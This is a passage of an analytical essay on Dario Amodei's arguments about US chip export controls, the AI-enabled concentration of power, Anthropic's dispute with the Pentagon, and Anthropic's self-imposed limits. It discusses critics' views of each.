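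In November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by using chips remotely in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may also have bought some of Nvidia's best chips without the required licences.

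Early reports suggest the rule could delay Chinese models. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but American companies' defences against distillation helped to delay it, and the new rule could push it into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes Chinese developers under pressure from both the rule and the defences against distillation. These forecasts were made within weeks of the rule, and Moonshot's assumes a complete loss of access, although the rule allows for licences.

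Raschka's method gives a rough estimate of what would happen if the interval between releases doubled. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, and it falls another day behind every day until a better model replaces it. If each new Moonshot model arrived two months behind, the gap would grow to eight months before the next release with a six-month interval, and to fourteen with a twelve-month interval. Even with the longer interval, the gap would reach the bottom of Anthropic's range for only about two months of each cycle. It would be larger if a shortage of chips also made each new model weaker, and smaller if another Chinese company released a good model in between. If loopholes explain the small gap, it should widen clearly during 2027. If it stays at three or four months even though Chinese companies have lost their rented chips and can distil much less, Amodei's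 case will be much weaker.

Amodei's better argument is about the number of copies each country can run, not the gap between models. Suppose both sides had equally good AI, and the United States could run the 50 million geniuses of his January 2026 essay. With 7 to 11 times less compute, China could run only about 5 to 7 million. This would give the United States a serious military advantage that no benchmark would show. But the world would still be bipolar, because several million geniuses would make China a formidable power.

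### Objections to the controls

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may speed up China's progress by pushing its engineers to do more with less compute. Amodei replies that DeepSeek had plenty of chips, so scarcity wasn't the main reason for its innovations. Anthropic adds that finding more efficient methods takes many experiments, and so a lot of compute. These replies are convincing for DeepSeek in 2025, but less so for companies that have since faced much worse chip shortages.

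The controls might also push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic answers that Beijing's big investment programmes began years before the controls, and that China still lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines and can't produce enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei's output is falling relative to Nvidia's, which supports this answer. But if Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold, in line with the world's new capacity, Huawei's could fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's and still grow by a quarter.

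The disagreement is partly about when powerful AI will arrive. Amodei expects it by 2030, so he discounts the prospect of China catching up in chips. If it takes until 2040, the controls may have helped create the competitor they were meant to hold back.

On smuggling, Amodei argues that a country can hide $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. In one case that Anthropic cites, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That is more than the $1 billion Amodei says a country can hide, but far less than he thinks powerful AI requires. At DeepSeek's reported prices, a million chips would cost about $20 billion.

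Distillation is a harder problem for his 2025 argument, because it transfers abilities without transferring chips. Amodei set it aside in that essay and took DeepSeek's account of its training at face value. Anthropic now treats it as half of the problem, and argues that a chip shortage would hinder it too, since copying a model still requires a minimum amount of compute. A shortage would also limit a country that stole a powerful model, because it would still need chips to run millions of copies.

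Brookings also argues that broad controls reduce American companies' sales. Anthropic doesn't sell chips, so it doesn't lose those sales, and it stands to gain from the controls. Chinese companies compete with it by offering good models at much lower prices, and The Business Times reports that the new measures threaten that advantage. Rules against distillation would protect Anthropic's products. Amodei says that export controls are "not a way to duck the competition" and that American companies still have to build better models.

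His motives are a reason to rely less on claims that only Anthropic can vouch for, though they don't settle whether he is right. Epoch AI, AISI and Raschka measured the size of the gap and the distribution of chips independently of Anthropic. The American government's testing centre also examined GLM-5.3 and called it the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. No such independent evidence supports the promise of a 12 to 24 month lead, which is the part of the case that most favours Anthropic.

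## What he says and does about the power of his own government and his own company

If the export controls work, the American government and a few American companies will hold a technology that Amodei thinks could end free government. He wrote most fully about that danger in *The Adolescence of Technology*. A month later, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on the military's use of Claude, and he had to act on what he had written.

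### How AI could help someone seize power

Today's dictators depend on people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei thinks AI would free rulers from that dependence. He describes four ways they could use it:

- **Fully autonomous weapons.** Millions or billions of armed drones, coordinated by powerful AI, could defeat any army. They could also follow every citizen around.
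- **Surveillance.** AI could break into computer systems everywhere, read the world's electronic messages and make sense of them. A government could then list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so openly.
- **Propaganda.** An AI agent that got to know someone over years could shape all of their opinions. Amodei points to the hold that today's much weaker chatbots already have on some users.
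- **Strategic planning.** AI could advise a ruler on diplomacy, war and the economy, and on how best to use the drones, surveillance and propaganda. Amodei calls this a "virtual Bismarck", after the statesman who unified Germany.

He considers several reasons to worry less but sees problems with each. Nuclear weapons might deter a conqueror, but powerful AI might find the submarines that carry them or attack the satellites that detect launches. A conqueror might also use surveillance and propaganda to take over a country without any clear moment for a nuclear response. Other countries could build defences only if they had comparable AI. Even if several powers balanced each other, each could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI of its own.

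All of this is a forecast, and the obstacles Amodei described in 2024 affect some of these methods more than others. Surveillance would probably come before a drone army, because it needs computing power and records that companies and governments mostly hold already, while a drone army needs factories and raw materials.

### Whom he fears, in order

Amodei looks at who has the most access to AI, who starts with the most political power, and who has a history of repression. He ranks four groups, starting with the most dangerous:

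1. **The Chinese Communist Party.** China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used against the Uyghurs. Amodei thinks the Chinese people are the likeliest victims.
2. **Democracies that are competitive in AI.** They need some of these tools to resist autocracies. But AI takes so few people to operate that a government could get around the safeguards that normally keep its army and intelligence services from turning on its citizens. Amodei compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.
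3. **Non-democratic countries with large data centres.** Most of them don't build frontier models, but they could seize data centres on their territory and use the AI for their own ends.
4. **AI companies.** They control data centres, know best how to use their models, and could try to brainwash their many users. Amodei ranks them last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and because much of what an AI autocracy requires would be illegal for them to build. He admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for him to raise the subject.

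Amodei ranks China first because of its government and its record. If he ranked countries only by their access to AI, the United States would come before China, so he is assuming that American safeguards will hold. He writes that such safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, but he doesn't say which democracies.

### A rule for democracies

He says democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He completely rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He accepts that democracies may need autonomous weapons and AI strategists, but wants strict safeguards on both. His main fear is that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

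Amodei doesn't think existing American law is enough to prevent mass surveillance with AI. The Constitution probably allows the government to record everything people say to each other in public. Nobody could sort through that many recordings before, but AI could use them to work out the loyalties of most citizens.

The rule bans only domestic surveillance, and Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work, so it is unclear how closely the United States could watch its allies' citizens. But he wants an international taboo on the worst abuses, and thinks some of them should count as crimes against humanity.

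In June 2026 Amodei turned the rule into four proposals for American law:

- Autonomous weapons, and any systems that direct them, should answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. A court or legal panel could hold an "off switch", or developers could train the systems to seek out and obey legitimate authority.
- The government should not use fully autonomous weapons inside the country, and the ban should ideally cover the police as well as the military.
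- Congress should close the data-broker loophole, which lets the government buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk.
- Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory case, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

The loophole is the most urgent of these, because the data is already for sale. The rule on weapons is meant to replace the soldier who refuses an unlawful order, a safeguard that automation removes. But if a weapon is trained to recognize legitimate authority, a company has to build in that judgement, and Amodei doesn't fully trust companies either.

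### Companies that behave like states

In the same essay, Amodei worries that soon neither governments nor companies can safely be "fully entrusted" with AI. He compares AI companies to the East India Company, a British trading firm that came to rule much of India, and to the powerful businesses of the American Gilded Age in the late 19th century. These companies captured the state or took on some of its functions. He wants outside regulation of AI companies, and more separation of power within them than is usual in private business.

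His example of the second is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under Anthropic's 2023 design, trustees with no financial stake in the company would eventually choose a majority of its directors. That is a real check on a chief executive, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and the public has no vote. When *60 Minutes*, the CBS news programme, asked Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered "no one" and said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few people making these decisions.

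Amodei also suggested in January that AI companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products as propaganda for themselves.

### The dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration calls the Department of War, ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case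 Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which cites the court record.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 26, 2026), Amodei refused to let the department use Anthropic's AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He rejected mass domestic surveillance on principle, and argued that where it is legal, the law hasn't caught up with AI. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly practical. He wrote that they "may prove critical" to national defence, but that today's AI isn't reliable enough to run them and the necessary safeguards don't exist. He had offered to help the department make these weapons more reliable.

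Amodei said the department threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. He pointed out that the first threat implies Claude is a danger to national security, while the second implies it is essential.

The next day President Trump announced the removal of Anthropic from all federal systems, Hegseth announced the supply chain label, and OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei responded with an angry internal post, which leaked. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he apologized for the post's tone, said Anthropic would sue, and offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost until the military could switch to another provider.

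The government had applied the label under two different laws, and the courts have split:

- In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on one designation. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process, according to a CNN report quoted by the defence blogger CDR Salamander (2026), in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*.
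- In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority held that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk.

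Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. As of November 20 the court had not decided whether to, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree. Meanwhile the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

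### Should a company set limits on an elected government?

According to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026), the Pentagon's position was that it must be free to make its own national-security decisions. Unlike a government, Amodei can't be voted out. A supplier's conditions might also hinder the Pentagon during a war. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) reads the ruling as confirming that the Pentagon doesn't have to rely on such a supplier.

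Amodei agrees with much of this. He accepts that the military makes military decisions and may choose other contractors. He says Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation, and he claims only the right to decline two kinds of work.

He has the better argument on that narrower question. The Pentagon could buy from OpenAI, and did, so Anthropic's refusal didn't stop it from doing anything. The supply chain label restricted other contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work, which went further than changing suppliers. Seventeen former US officials warned in a legal brief that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent reported for DefenseScoop in October.

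If only one company had powerful AI, its contract terms would limit the military much as laws do, but nobody would have voted for them. Amodei is already trying to make up for a law that Congress hasn't passed when he objects to surveillance. To his credit, he asked Congress to pass it four months after he raised the objection.

The dispute is good evidence that Amodei opposes mass surveillance, and better evidence than an essay, because he kept to his position after explicit threats and with a large contract at stake. His motives are harder to judge, because a reputation for principle is also valuable to Anthropic. He wrote in November that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond similarly.

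### Money from the Gulf

He was more flexible about investors. In July 2025, the same month as the Pentagon contract, *WIRED* published a memo in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that it is hard to run a company on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He argued that staying at the frontier would be much harder without Gulf money. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined an Anthropic funding round that September.

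Amodei distinguished between taking money and handing over technology, and still opposed building large training clusters in the region. This fits his ranking, in which the danger from such countries is that they could seize data centres. But he recognized that investors gain influence when a company hopes they will invest again. In the memo, he accepted a compromise of his principles when refusing the money might have lost Anthropic its place among the leading companies.

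### Anthropic's limits on itself

The embedded evaluators Amodei promised in September 2026 had started work at Anthropic by November. They are to check the company's safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

Karpf rejects the comparison because bank supervisors have legal authority. He asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn far less than the engineers they work beside, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. If investors in Anthropic fund competitive salaries, he thinks the evaluators won't be independent. The arrangement reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. He also accuses Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself, and of favouring only rules that give Anthropic an advantage.

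The charge of self-regulation was too strong even in September, since Amodei had already proposed in June that the government be able to block unsafe models. In November he went further and asked for a law requiring embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz quotes passages in which Amodei also says that states should remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and that companies that comply with the law should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Karpf's point about advantage is harder to dismiss, because a law that requires what Anthropic already does would cost its competitors more. Until such a law exists, Anthropic can end the evaluators' access at any time.

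Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, while Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days (Parekh 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters). The company's wait is less than a quarter of what he thinks the law should require. This is consistent with his view that companies need common rules, since a company that waits alone loses ground to those that don't, but it also shows how little delay Anthropic will accept on its own.

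Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This could be a bigger sacrifice, though only the company knows whether it would have been ready to start in November. Its shares, which had begun trading on November 19, rose about 8% early on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected the limits to hurt the business much.

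In February 2026, however, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Mowshowitz objects more broadly that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and that this leads other companies to race too.

Amodei concedes part of this in his November essay. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He promises to stop if AI can't be built safely, but leaves that decision to Anthropic's judgement, whereas its earlier commitments tied a pause to conditions it had published in advance.

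In the same month, Anthropic refused the Pentagon and gave up its promise to pause. The refusal put a contract at risk, and Anthropic could have lost its lead if it had paused while its competitors continued. Amodei can argue that less careful developers would have taken over, but a company that mainly wanted to win would make the same argument. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the business and sometimes doesn't, and that it isn't always obvious when the company had a choice.

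### Consent, and decisions made by AI

In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Lovely (2026) thinks this discussion starts too late. In Lovely's view, a legitimate democratic process would first decide whether to build powerful AI at all, and no public would vote for a machine meant to replace its labour. Lovely also quotes a September 2026 CBS interview in which Amodei was asked whether he would give up the technology to the government. Amodei answered that one government could abuse it as easily as one company could. He preferred oversight by several elected governments, which he said would be "the work of years".

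That timetable is a problem for him, because he expects powerful AI much sooner. His reply to the larger objection is that many others can build it, so the world will get it with or without Anthropic. This may be a good reason to build carefully, but it doesn't give anyone a say. The nearest thing to consent in his programme is a legislature with the power to block models, and Congress hasn't yet created that power.

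In late November the argument turned to whether people should let AI make decisions for them. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should hand some authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed sources, an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and Amodei's remarks. In February, for instance, he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI.

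Amodei called the idea that he wants people to surrender their free will "absurd". He opposes government by AI for the same reason he opposes autocracy, which is that people would lose the right to govern themselves even if it made better decisions. He sees automating a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug, as different and often desirable. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) says that Axios stood by its report.

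His distinction accounts for most of the remarks that Mills collected, but not for one from *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He offered this only as a possibility and suggested that the AI's judgements could derive from human values, but distributing resources is a large part of governing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his denial did not address his earlier remarks.

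Tasks are also hard to separate from government in AI research. Claude was already writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September. Each piece of that work is a task, but together they help determine how capable the next model will be and how soon it arrives. Amodei accepts that people must keep supervising this process, because otherwise AI could advance faster than they can control it.
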